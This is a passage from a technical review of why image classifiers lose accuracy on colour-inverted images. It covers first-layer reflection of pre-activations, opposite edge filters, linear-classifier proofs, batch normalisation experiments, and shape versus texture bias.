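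Reported accuracies on negatives also disagree for photographs, though by less. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 ten times from different random starting points. It averaged 82.8% on regular images and 32.7% on negatives. Hosseini and colleagues' seven-layer network had practically the same accuracy on regular images, 82.78%, but scored 45.51% on negatives.

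Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the 13-point gap, because the standard deviation across Le and Kayal's ten runs was only 1.7 points. Their network had fewer layers than the usual VGG and larger filters in the first layer, and they augmented the training images with crops, rotations and flips. Either the architecture or the augmentation could be responsible. An effect of augmentation would be consistent with the digit results, but nobody has tested for one on these two networks.

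The large drop in classifiers' accuracy on negative images is well established, but each reported figure applies only to the network and set-up tested. A ten-point difference between two models from different papers is almost no evidence that one handles negatives better.

### Larger collections and larger models

Le and Kayal also tested ResNet-18, a deeper and more modern convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.4% on regular images to 11.6% on negatives. The network kept 22% of its regular accuracy, compared with 39% for the one trained on CIFAR-10, but still scored far above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

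Random shifts of hue and saturation, kept small enough not to distort the shapes in the picture, reduced accuracy much less than colour inversion did. Accuracy on the shifted images was 61.4% for CIFAR-10 and 31.0% for Tiny ImageNet, about two to three times the accuracy on negatives.

Most of the evidence on networks trained on full ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is about hue. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) made "opponent colour" images, which have the opposite hues but the same luminance as the originals. This is close to inverting only the hue, so light parts of the picture stay light. Six people each saw 1,120 images, some altered and some not, for 200 milliseconds per image, and chose among 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair and truck. Three ImageNet networks did about as well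 as the people on the altered images.

Later networks did better still. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered image. The models were more accurate than people on 12 kinds, including opposite-hue images. The models included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. Across all 17 kinds, the amount of training data mattered most, and being a transformer made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the amount of data.

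These scores somewhat overstate how well the models would do on negatives. People saw each picture only briefly, followed by a burst of noise to cut short further processing. The scoring also pooled each network's 1,000 classes into 16, so mistaking one breed of dog for another did not count as an error. The main problem is that none of the 17 kinds is a true negative. If reversed brightness causes most of the drop in accuracy, as the results on grey-scale traffic signs suggest, a model could pass the opposite-hue test easily and still fail on negatives.

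Semantic adversarial examples can still exist when a model's average accuracy is high. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency, which is how often a model and a person are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Consistency with people stayed low on the opposite-hue images and the other 11 kinds where models were more accurate, and it did not improve in the more robust models. If people get 90% of a set right, a model gets 95%, and their errors are unrelated, then the model is wrong and the people are right on 4.5% of the images.

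More recent models have continued to improve on distorted images in general. *LAION-C* (2025) used newly designed distortions, including mosaics, glitches, occlusion and luminance changes, to test models trained on web-scale collections. The best models matched or slightly beat people, while older ResNets were far behind on the most complex distortions. A current model would therefore probably lose less accuracy on negatives than the small networks of 2017 did, though this evidence is indirect. How accurately transformers and CLIP-type models classify negatives of ImageNet photographs remains an open question.

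Testing models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures on negatives would also be a different experiment, because the 2017 design depends on the training set containing no negatives. Nobody can guarantee this for web pictures, which probably include scanned film, X-rays and inverted graphics. Geirhos and colleagues raise the same difficulty about CLIP, which they think was probably trained on more grey-scale and low-contrast images than other models were. A good score could then come from negatives in the training data, and would not show that the model had learned to ignore polarity.

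### Why accuracy cannot identify the cause

Hosseini and Poovendran concluded from the fall in accuracy that networks do not recognise the meaning of objects and possibly only memorise their inputs. The test can't establish this, because inversion changes polarity, hue and the overall brightness of most images at once, and a classifier that depended on any one of these could fail. The average digit image, for example, goes from mostly black to mostly white.

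Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, raise a general form of this objection to benchmarks that compare networks with human vision. Most of these benchmarks test models on images in which several cues to the right answer occur together, so a model that relies on texture can match the responses of a brain that relies on shape. The researchers argue for changing one cue at a time to test a specific hypothesis, as experimental psychologists do, and they supply image sets for 30 such experiments.

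Accuracy on negatives is somewhat more informative than accuracy on an ordinary benchmark because the images have been deliberately altered, but inversion changes several things at once. A few of the comparisons above partly separate these changes. The grey-scale signs show that classifiers can fail without a change in hue, and the gap between 1 − x and −x shows that a uniform shift in brightness can matter a great deal even when every edge is unchanged. Neither comparison shows how much each change contributes to the drop in accuracy on colour photographs. A network that recognises shapes well, but only as light shapes on a dark background, could score as badly on negative digits as one that had memorised its training set.

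## What colour inversion does inside a network

The first layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of pixel values. Replacing each pixel value x by 1 − x flips the sign of a weighted sum and adds the total of its weights, which explains much of how classifiers respond to negatives. Derivations below without a citation are original and follow directly from the definitions.

### Inversion reflects a unit's response

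Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, called the bias. The total is the pre-activation a, so called because the network then applies a non-linear function to it:

a = Σwx + b

Putting 1 − x in place of x gives the pre-activation for the negative:

a′ = Σw(1 − x) + b = (Σw + 2b) − a

A mid-grey image, with every channel of every pixel at 0.5, produces the pre-activation Σw/2 + b, which is half the constant in brackets. Inverting an image therefore reflects a unit's pre-activation about this value. If mid-grey gives 0.1 and an image gives 0.6, the inverted image gives −0.4.

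The effect of inversion on a unit depends on what the unit measures. A unit that averages two pixels gives 0.45 on the patch [0.4, 0.5] and 0.55 on its negative, which is a small change. A unit that subtracts green from red gives 0.4 on the orange pixel (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and −0.4 on its blue negative. Its weights sum to zero and it has no bias, so inversion flips the sign of its response for any image.

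### An edge filter and its opposite

Edge detectors also have weights that sum to zero. For example, the filter [−1, +1] responds when the right-hand pixel is lighter than the left-hand one. On the patch [0.2, 0.9] it gives −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, and on its negative, [0.8, 0.1], it gives −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7.

Most convolutional networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The 0.7 stays the same and the −0.7 becomes 0. The edge in the negative is just as strong, but this unit's output is the same as for a blank patch. The opposite filter, [+1, −1], gives 0 for the original and 0.7 for the negative.

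| Output after ReLU | Patch [0.2, 0.9] | Negative [0.8, 0.1] |
|---|---|---|
| Filter [−1, +1] | 0.7 | 0 |
| Filter [+1, −1] | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the two | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A unit in the next layer that adds the two outputs with equal weights gets 0.7 for either polarity, so two layers can represent an edge without its polarity. A single unit can't, because if an edge raises its response above the mid-grey level, the negative of that edge must lower it below that level.

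Le and Kayal tested a broader version of this point by training tiny networks to tell diagonal edges of random colours from random noise. A single unit with no hidden layer did no better than chance, at about 50% accuracy. Adding a hidden layer of one, two or three units raised accuracy to 92.0%, 98.5% and 99.9% respectively after 1,000 training steps.

### Opposite filters in trained networks

Trained networks contain pairs of nearly opposite filters. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) found the most nearly opposite filter for each filter in AlexNet, using cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites and about 0 for unrelated filters. In the first layer the values clustered well below zero, while those for random filters were close to zero. The pairing grew weaker in deeper layers.

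They reasoned that a ReLU deletes half of every filter's response, so the network has to learn a second filter to recover that half. To test this, they built a unit called CReLU, which passes on the positive and negative parts of each response as separate outputs. In an ImageNet network with CReLU in its first four layers, the paired filters disappeared.

A network that has both filters of a pair can still treat them differently. When the filters are exact opposites and have no bias, inverting the image swaps their outputs. The result stays the same only if the next layer gives both outputs the same weights. Shang and colleagues measured how similar these weights were in a CReLU network trained on ImageNet. The average correlation was 0.37 in the first layer and between 0.13 and 0.46 in the next six, where 1 would mean identical treatment. For outputs from different pairs, it was between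 0.08 and 0.17. The network therefore uses polarity as information, although it treats the two polarities of an edge somewhat more alike than unrelated features.

Le and Kayal found something similar in an ordinary VGG-16 network. They measured how well individual units could separate edges of random colours from noise, using the best threshold for each unit. The best units in the first two layers reached only 56% to 63%. From the third layer on, at least one unit reached about 90% for most orientations, but only 18% of all units reached 75%.

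Ordinary training gives a network little reason to become more invariant to colour inversion, because it lowers the loss only on regular images, not on negatives. Regular images do encourage some invariance, since a dark bird against the sky and a pale bird against a forest have the same label but outlines of opposite polarity. A few units will therefore probably respond to both polarities, especially in networks trained on varied photographs.

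Ignoring polarity also reduces accuracy. Shang and colleagues compared CReLU with units that take the absolute value of each response, which removes its sign. When they replaced the first four layers of an ImageNet network, the error rate was 39.82% with CReLU and 41.12% with absolute values. With nine layers replaced, the rates were 40.15% and 43.33%. The CReLU networks had more weights, which may account for part of the gap. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a CReLU network with half as many weights as the absolute-value network still made fewer errors (33.68% against 35.00%). Keeping polarity therefore seems to improve accuracy on regular photographs by one to a few percentage points, which is enough for training to favour it.

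### A classifier with one layer

The reflection formula is exact only for the first layer, because the ReLU changes what later layers receive. A linear softmax classifier has only that layer, and its pre-activations are the class scores s. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities without changing their order. Inversion changes the score of class k to

s′ₖ = cₖ − sₖ

where cₖ is the sum of that class's weights plus twice its bias, or twice its score on a mid-grey image. If mid-grey gets the same score for every class, the constants are equal and inversion exactly reverses the ranking. The class that came first on the regular image comes last on the negative.

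When the constants differ, a weaker result still holds. A linear classifier can be right on both an image and its negative only for images of a single class (ignoring ties). With ten equally common classes, this is at most 10% of the images. The reason is that one class's lead over another on mid-grey is the average of its leads on the image and on the negative. A class that wins on both must therefore also win on mid-grey, and only one class can do that.

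In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a softmax classifier trained on regular MNIST digits scored 0% on negatives. If inversion exactly reversed the classifier's ranking of the digits, accuracy would be almost that low, because the classifier would be right on a negative only if it had ranked the correct digit last on the regular image.

Bergman (2018), in *Symmetry constrained machine learning*, proved a similar result for some deeper networks. Bergman scaled the pixels from −1 to +1, so that inversion changes x to −x, and used a network without biases, with tanh as its non-linear function. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the minus sign passes through every layer and all the scores change sign. If the network classifies an image correctly, it must therefore misclassify the negative, so the accuracies on regular images and on negatives can't add up to more than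 100%. On 8×8-pixel handwritten digits, Bergman measured 84% on regular images and 0.1% on negatives. A network with biases, for which the proof no longer holds, scored 81% and 2%.

### Training a linear classifier on both versions

A short proof shows that the obvious defence, adding the negatives to the training set with their original labels, makes the training images useless for a linear softmax classifier.

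Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value makes the values run from −0.5 to 0.5 and turns inversion into a change of sign. This doesn't change which functions the classifier can compute, because the biases can compensate for the shift. Let L(W, b) be the total loss over all images and their negatives, with weights W and biases b.

1. Changing W to −W gives each image the scores that its negative had, and the reverse. Both have the same label, so the total stays the same: L(−W, b) = L(W, b).
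2. The softmax loss is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two settings is never higher than the average of its values at those settings.
3. Halfway between W and −W is zero. Therefore L(0, b) ≤ ½L(W, b) + ½L(−W, b) = L(W, b).

Replacing all the classifier's weights with zeros never increases the loss, whatever the weights were. Only the biases remain, so the classifier ignores the image and gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set.

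With two classes, if the correct class's score leads by 2 on the regular image and trails by 2 on the negative, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, an average of 1.13. If the scores are tied on both images, both losses are 0.69. The 2-point gap raises the loss on the negative more than it lowers the loss on the regular image.

In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the softmax classifier reached only about 15% accuracy on its own training images when these included both the originals and their inverted versions. The paper attributes this to the data not being linearly separable, which is true but only means that no linear classifier can get every image right. The proof explains why the accuracy is so close to chance. Always answering with the most common digit would score about 11% on MNIST, and a classifier whose weights have not quite shrunk to zero can do slightly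 better.

The same argument applies to Bergman's network without biases, using the scores instead of the weights. Bergman's theorem allows up to 50% accuracy on each version after training on both, but the network reached only 12% and 9%. Training minimises the loss rather than maximising accuracy, and the loss is lowest when all the scores are equal. With biases, the network reached 68% and 69%.

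Networks with a hidden layer and ReLUs can avoid the problem by adding the outputs of opposite filters. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the small networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 8% on negative digits after training only on ordinary digits, but did well on both kinds after training on both.

### What inversion leaves unchanged

Any image is a sum of a constant and many waves, each with its own spacing, direction, height (amplitude) and position (phase). The Fourier transform calculates these. For example, if an image contains a single wave, 0.5 + 0.3 sin(t), its negative is 0.5 − 0.3 sin(t). The wave in the negative has the same spacing, direction and amplitude, but its peaks are where the troughs were.

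Let X(f) be the Fourier transform of one colour channel x at frequency f. Colour inversion replaces x with 1 − x. The transform of a constant is zero at every frequency except f = 0, so the transform of 1 − x is −X(f) at every other frequency. Inversion therefore flips the sign of every wave in the image but leaves its amplitude |X(f)| unchanged. At f = 0, the mean of the channel changes from m to 1 − m.

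The amplitude spectrum describes how much of an image consists of coarse or fine patterns and in which directions they run. A classifier that used only this information, without the mean, would give the same answer to an image and its negative, so reliance on texture in this narrow sense can't explain the failure. Reliance on texture in the everyday sense can still explain it, because inversion turns a leopard's dark spots on a light coat into light spots on a dark coat, and a filter can tell these apart.

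Inversion also preserves the variances of the colour channels and the correlations between them, because reversing two quantities together leaves the relation between them intact. For example, deeper blues tend to be darker in daylight, and full colour inversion roughly keeps this link because it reverses both hue and brightness. Inverting only one of them breaks it. *Visual perception and natural illumination* (Murray and Adams, 2019) discusses a viral photograph of a dress that some people see as white and gold and others as blue and black. People disagree much less about a version that breaks the link between blue and dark.

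Inversion reverses the sign of skewness, which is positive when most values are low and a few are very high. Photographs are a natural place to look for this asymmetry.

### Light and dark in photographs

Cooper and Norcia (2015), in *Predicting Cortical Dark/Bright Asymmetries from Natural Image Statistics and Early Visual Transforms*, compared each point in 200 photographs of natural scenes with its surroundings and recorded whether it was darker or brighter, and by how much. In total, the dark differences were 1.4 times as large as the bright ones. Faint differences were about equally often dark or bright, while stronger ones tended to be dark. Cooper and Norcia suggest that shadows between objects are one cause. The human eye may be adapted to this. Ratliff, Borghuis and colleagues (2010), in *Retina is structured to process an excess of darkness in natural scenes*, report that retinal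 cells responding to dark spots outnumber those responding to light ones.

Part of this asymmetry comes from how Cooper and Norcia measured contrast. They divided each difference in brightness by the local brightness, as the eye roughly does, which enlarges differences in dark areas. They also found an excess of dark at coarse scales in artificial noise whose brightness values were symmetric about the average. The negative of such noise is as likely as the noise itself, so this excess must come from the division. Image classifiers usually don't divide by local brightness, and they receive ordinary image files in which cameras have already brightened the dark tones, so the asymmetry in their inputs is probably smaller than 1.4.

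Polarity helps a classifier tell classes apart only when it differs between them. For example, an airplane is often a dark shape against a bright sky. An asymmetry common to all photographs doesn't help in this way, but it means that the training set contains few images with the opposite polarity, so the classifier can rely on polarity without increasing its training loss.

Lighting also has regularities of this kind. Murray and Adams review evidence that light in natural scenes tends to come from above and that brightness rises with height. People use this to judge shape. They see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump and one that is lighter at the bottom as a dent, so inverting the image makes the bump look like a dent and vice versa.

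Networks seem to pick up lighting regularities too. In *Visual Search Asymmetry*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) used an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network in a model that searches a display for a target. People find a vertically shaded target among items shaded in the opposite direction more easily than they find a horizontally shaded one. The model showed the same asymmetry without being trained to search, and it matched the human pattern in five of six experiments. When they retrained the network on photographs with the natural biases removed or reversed, the asymmetries disappeared or changed. This is good evidence that networks learn about lighting from photographs, but it is only indirect evidence about polarity because the lighting test compared vertical with horizontal shading.

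Object colours are the most obvious regularity. Le and Kayal suggest that a simple green detector helps a CIFAR-10 network recognise frogs and deer, a blue one birds, airplanes and ships, and a red one cars. They also cite work in which changing a body of water from green to blue changed the predictions of three ImageNet networks. On an inverted image, the colour detectors would respond to the wrong classes or to none.

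### Four explanations and what they predict

Researchers have offered several explanations for the failure on negatives. These explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of partial inversion.

| Explanation | Reverse only the hue | Negate a grey-scale image | Add a constant to every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised inputs | Harm, if pixels change a lot | Large harm | Harm, if the constant is large |
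| Reliance on hue | Large harm | No harm | Little harm |
| Reliance on polarity | Little harm | Large harm | Little harm |
| Shift in input statistics | Little harm | Large harm if the image is mostly dark or mostly light | Large harm |

**Memorised inputs.** Hosseini and colleagues argued that networks have enough capacity to memorise their training images. On this view, a network does well on ordinary test images because they lie near training images from the same class, but does badly on negatives because they lie far from all the training images. This predicts poor accuracy on negatives of every kind, which fits the results for digits and traffic signs. It fits photographs less well, because a network that only matched pixels should have been near chance on their negatives, and the deepest network classified almost half of them correctly. The explanation is also hard to test because it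 doesn't specify which changes move an image far from the training images. ImageNet networks classified opposite-hue pictures well, even though many of the pixels change a great deal.

Reliance on hue does not explain why networks fail on negatives of traffic signs, because they did as badly on grey-scale negatives as on colour ones. It is a better explanation for photographs. When Le and Kayal trained a network on copies with shifted hue and saturation, but no negatives, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 negatives rose from 32.7% to 51.3%. That was still 31 points below its accuracy on regular images. Hue is probably part of the problem for small photographs, and brightness is probably most of the rest.

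The grey-scale signs and the edge-filter example both support the explanation that the network relies on polarity. Le and Kayal tested this more directly by replacing a network's first layer with units that subtract the average from each patch, apply the same filter to every colour channel, take the absolute value in each channel and add the results. For such a unit, the reflection formula gives a′ = −a before the absolute value, so the output should be the same for an image and its negative. On CIFAR-10, the measured outputs differed by about one part in ten million. Accuracy on negatives was 76.3%, more than double the ordinary network's, while accuracy on regular images fell from 82.8% to 77.5%.

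This is strong evidence that the damage begins in the first layer. It doesn't isolate the effect of polarity, because these units also discard overall brightness and most information about hue. Le and Kayal don't explain why accuracy still fell by 1.2 points on negatives when the first layer's outputs were practically identical. They also report a correlation of −0.96 between how much a network's edge responses vary with colour and how well it keeps its accuracy on negatives, but this adds little because it mostly reflects the difference between networks with the new units and networks without them.

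**Shift in input statistics.** By the reflection formula, inverting a uniform patch of value v changes a unit's pre-activation by Σw × (1 − 2v). The change is the full Σw for an MNIST background, where v = 0, and close to zero for a patch near mid-grey. If this shift causes the errors, inversion should harm digits much more than photographs, which matches the order of the results. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* also found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training images, roughly doubled accuracy on negatives, though the next section shows that its role is more complicated.

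A change in average brightness can't fully explain the effect of inversion, even on digits. The blogger's rebuilt network did far worse on −x than on 1 − x, although the average pixel in −x (about −0.13) is much closer to that of a regular digit (0.13) than the average pixel in 1 − x (0.87) is. The reason may be that −x has no positive values, so any unit with positive weights and no bias outputs zero everywhere. On 1 − x, the same unit responds to the light background and outputs zero only along the strokes, so later layers can still use the digit's outline.

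## Training experiments that isolate the cause

Comparing published classifiers is a poor way to separate the rival explanations, because two networks usually differ in several ways at once. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini's group instead used the same architecture throughout and changed only the training images. The network was a small version of VGG, with six convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It learned to classify all of its training images correctly, and each reported result is an average over five runs.

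### Similar test scores, different results on negatives

The researchers trained the network separately on three versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. The first contained only regular images. The second also contained their negatives, with the same labels. The third contained the same images as the second, but each negative had the label of the next class on the list, so the negative of an automobile was labelled "bird" and the negative of a truck, the last class, was labelled "airplane".

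| Training images | Regular images | Negatives, true labels | Negatives, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular only | 79.7% | 38.7% | not tested |
| Regular and negatives | 78.3% | 78.5% | not tested |
| Regular, and negatives with shifted labels | 75.4% | 4.2% | 75.7% |

The three accuracies on regular photographs were within 4.3 points of one another, but on negatives with their true labels they ranged from 4.2% to 78.5%. The contrast was sharper on handwritten digits, where all three networks scored 99.5% on regular digits but 28.3%, 99.5% and 0% on negatives.

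An ordinary test set contains no negatives, so accuracy on it doesn't measure this difference. Anyone choosing among the three photograph networks by test accuracy would pick the one trained only on regular images, which misclassifies about 60% of the negatives.

The network trained on shifted labels separates negative automobiles from other negatives about as well as it separates regular automobiles from other regular images, but it gives the negatives the wrong label. This shows that a network can classify photographs well without having learned what the objects look like in a form that carries over to negatives.

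This network's results also show that a photograph is easy to tell from its negative. Of the negatives it gave either the true label or the shifted one, about 95% got the shifted label (75.7 out of 79.9). Photographs therefore contain plenty of cues to polarity and hue, and training will use them if that lowers the loss.

### Leaving out the negatives of one class

The network trained on both versions with the correct labels could have succeeded by becoming invariant to inversion, or by learning twenty separate patterns, ten regular and ten negative, and giving both patterns in each pair the same label. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) reports that a network can be robust on categories it was trained on in transformed versions without having invariant internal responses. On categories it was trained on only in untransformed versions, robustness was associated with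 invariance.

To separate the two possibilities, Hosseini's group trained the network on all the regular images plus the negatives of nine classes, and tested it on negatives of the tenth. They left out each class in turn and averaged the results. The test images were negatives of training images. The network classified the regular versions perfectly, so a fully invariant network would have scored 100% on the negatives.

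They ran the test with and without batch normalisation. The table also includes fully connected networks, which have no convolutional filters.

| Network and images | Batch normalisation | Trained on regular images only | Trained on negatives of nine classes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, digits | no | 12.2% | 0% |
| Convolutional, digits | yes | 28.3% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional, photographs | no | 21.4% | 15.6% |
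| Convolutional, photographs | yes | 38.7% | 75.8% |
| Fully connected, digits | no | 8% | 0% |
| Fully connected, digits | yes | 8% | 0% |

The last column gives accuracy on negatives of the missing class, and the column before it gives accuracy on negatives of all classes.

With batch normalisation, the convolutional network correctly classified 97.7% of the negatives of a digit it had been trained on only in regular form. This is strong evidence that an ordinary convolutional network can ignore polarity, and that it fails on negatives mainly because training on regular images does too little to teach it this. The evidence is weaker for photographs, where accuracy nearly doubled but the network still misclassified a quarter of the negatives of images it had learned perfectly.

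The researchers also compared the second convolutional layer's outputs for one image of a 9 and its negative. The outputs differed in a network trained only on regular images, but were similar in one also trained on negatives of the digits 0 to 8. A single digit is weak evidence, but the result fits the argument that a network needs at least two layers to represent an edge regardless of its polarity.

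### The role of batch normalisation

For each filter, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of the responses in the current batch of training images and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. After training, it normally replaces the batch mean and standard deviation with stored averages from the training batches.

Hosseini's group suggested that batch normalisation helps because it was designed to keep the statistics of each layer's inputs stable, and negatives have different input statistics from regular images. This is a conjecture, since the group compared networks with and without batch normalisation but reported no measurements of those statistics. At test time, a batch normalisation layer normally uses stored averages and applies the same scaling and offset to every image, so it can't re-centre a negative.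 If the group's layers worked this way, the benefit must come from the weights learned during training.

The conjecture also does not easily explain the zeros in the table. Adding negatives of nine classes brings the training images closer to the test images, which should reduce any harm from shifted statistics. Without batch normalisation, however, adding them lowered accuracy on the missing class from 12.2% to 0% on digits and from 21.4% to 15.6% on photographs.

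Another possible explanation is that polarity becomes a cue for "not the missing class". Suppose the negatives of the digit 9 are missing. Every negative in the training set then has one of the other nine labels, so the rule "if the image is a negative, it isn't a 9" is correct for the entire training set. The loss favours this rule. For a softmax classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class k is

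∂L/∂sₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. On a negative, y₉ is always 0, so the derivative is p₉, which is always positive. Each training step on a negative therefore tends to lower the score for "9" on negatives, and none raises it. The only steps that raise the score use regular 9s. These help with negative 9s only if the network uses the same features for both, such as edges whose polarity a later layer discards.

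A network that shares few features between the two versions should therefore do worse on the missing class than if it had been trained on no negatives, as happened without batch normalisation. But this doesn't explain why batch normalisation would lead a network to share more features. Batch normalisation can't be sufficient, because the fully connected networks scored 0% with it too. Checking whether these networks give the missing class an unusually low score on negatives of every class would test the explanation, but the paper doesn't report this.

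A related experiment is consistent with the network using polarity as a cue. The network was trained on all the regular digits and 10,000 negatives, which came from either four classes or eight. It did better on negatives of the remaining classes when the 10,000 came from eight. The rule "a negative is never this digit" holds in the training data for six digits when the negatives come from four classes, but for only two when they come from eight.

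Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to limit overfitting, slowed and stabilised training but did not change accuracy on the missing class.

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on regular images and retrained only the scales and offsets of its normalisation layers, on either corrupted or restyled images. This alone made the network considerably more robust to corruptions, or more reliant on shape. They concluded that the network had already learned the useful features but gave them little weight. Batch normalisation could help with negatives in a similar way, by making it easy for training to give more weight to features that don't depend on polarity. But they used a different kind of normalisation and did not test negatives.

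### Learning from negatives of letters

The negative images used in training can come from a different dataset. Hosseini's group combined the regular MNIST digits with notMNIST, a dataset of the letters A to J in many typefaces, and included the letters in both regular and negative form. They trained a network on the combined data with 20 classes, ten for digits and ten for letters. It classified negative digits with 99.8% accuracy, although it had seen none in training, compared with 29.1% for a network trained only on regular digits.

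Adding only 10 to 100 negative letters to the training set had the opposite effect, and accuracy on negative digits fell to 0%. With 10,000, it reached 99%. The polarity cue explains the fall well, because every negative in the training set was a letter and the network could learn that a negative is never a digit. With only a few negatives, this rule is easy to learn and removes much of the loss. With thousands, the network also has to tell ten negative letters apart, and the easiest way may be to reuse the features it has learned for regular letters. The drop to 0% occurred with batch normalisation, which therefore doesn't always prevent the shortcut.

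The researchers also gave letters and digits the same ten labels, so that the letter A and the digit 0 belonged to one class. Accuracy on negative digits was again 99.8%. In this version every label appears on some negatives, so the network can no longer use polarity to rule out the digits. If that shortcut caused the drop to 0%, a few negative letters should lower accuracy much less here. The researchers did not report testing this.

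Pre-training worked almost as well. A network trained on regular and negative letters for 100 epochs, then on regular digits alone for another 100, scored 95.4% on negative digits, so training on regular digits did not erase what it had learned from the letters. When the negative letters had shifted labels during pre-training, accuracy on negative digits was only about 30%, no better than without pre-training. The network therefore needs to see negatives with the same labels as the regular versions, because exposure to negatives alone is not enough.

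The group also measured invariance directly with the KL divergence, which compares the network's predicted probabilities for an image and its negative and is zero when they are identical. With correctly labelled letters, the divergence on digits was already low during pre-training, before the network had been trained on any digits.

Adding random-noise images and their negatives to the regular training digits did not improve accuracy on negative digits, which stayed at about 30%. The researchers made a noise dataset the size of MNIST, setting every pixel to a random number between 0 and 1 and giving each image a random label. They concluded that networks can fit any dataset but learn and generalise only structure.

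There is also a simpler reason why a network can't learn polarity from noise. If a pixel value x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so is 1 − x, and the negative of a noise image therefore looks like any other noise image. The network can only memorise which pairs share a label.

In the reverse test, the group trained a network on regular and negative letters and on regular noise images, then tested it on negatives of the noise. It scored 10%, which is chance. If its early layers had discarded polarity completely, it would have classified each noise image and its negative the same way and scored close to 100%. So the invariance a network learns from letters applies to images with strokes and outlines, and is not an exact property of its first layers.

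### Shape against colour, and shape against texture

Hosseini's group described all of these results in terms of "shape bias", psychologists' name for people's tendency to extend a new word to objects of the same shape more than to objects of the same colour or texture. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had applied the idea to image classifiers in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. They compared an ImageNet network's internal features for an object, such as a silver tuning fork, with its features for an object of the same shape (a black tuning fork) and one of the same colour (a silver guitar capo). The same-shape object was the closer match in 68% of trials on photographs from a psychology laboratory and in 97% on pictures from the web. The size of this bias varied greatly between copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights, although their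 accuracy was nearly the same.

Hosseini's group proposed accuracy on negatives as a larger-scale test of the same property, and concluded that convolutional networks don't have a shape bias by design. But Ritter and colleagues' test used web pictures with white backgrounds. A silver fork and a black fork are both darker than white, so their outlines have the same polarity. Inversion reverses that polarity, so a network could match the two forks and still fail on the negative of either.

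The best-known work on shape bias compares shape with texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that copies the style of one picture onto another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People and networks chose among 16 categories. The researchers counted only answers that matched one of the two cues, and calculated

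shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with the texture of each photograph replaced by the style of a random painting, its shape bias rose to 81%.

Geirhos and colleagues cite the work on negatives as evidence against a shape bias in networks, but their own experiment measures something different. They define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, like fur or a wall of bottles. The negative of a tabby cat keeps both its outline and its striped coat. Shape and texture both still indicate a cat, so a mistake on the negative can't show which one the network used.

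| Test | Position of outline | Polarity of outline | Texture | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, other colour (Ritter and colleagues) | kept | mostly kept | may change | changed |
| Conflicting cues (Geirhos and colleagues) | kept | may change | replaced | replaced |
| Grey-scale copy | kept | kept | kept | removed |
| Negative image | kept | reversed | kept, with light and dark swapped | reversed |

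A network with a strong shape bias can fail on colour-inverted images if it depends on which side of an outline is darker, while one that relies on texture can still classify them correctly if it ignores which stripes in a pattern are dark.

The texture experiments do support the larger point that training images strongly affect which cues a network uses. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, so shape and texture were equally complex. The researchers concluded that the texture bias comes mostly from ImageNet training.

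They then trained a ResNet-50 with different kinds of augmentation. Standard training on randomly cropped photographs gave a shape bias of 19.5%, against 28.4% with crops from the centre. Shape bias rose to 62.2% when they added colour distortion, blur and noise, used larger crops, altered more of the images and trained for longer. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. As in the experiments on negatives, a modest difference in ordinary accuracy accompanied a large difference in how the network classified altered images.

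### Newer tests and newer models

Researchers disagree about whether ImageNet networks prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the images with conflicting cues spread the texture across the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on outline icons. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing removed fine texture. When they cut the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. They concluded that these networks rely mostly on local shape.

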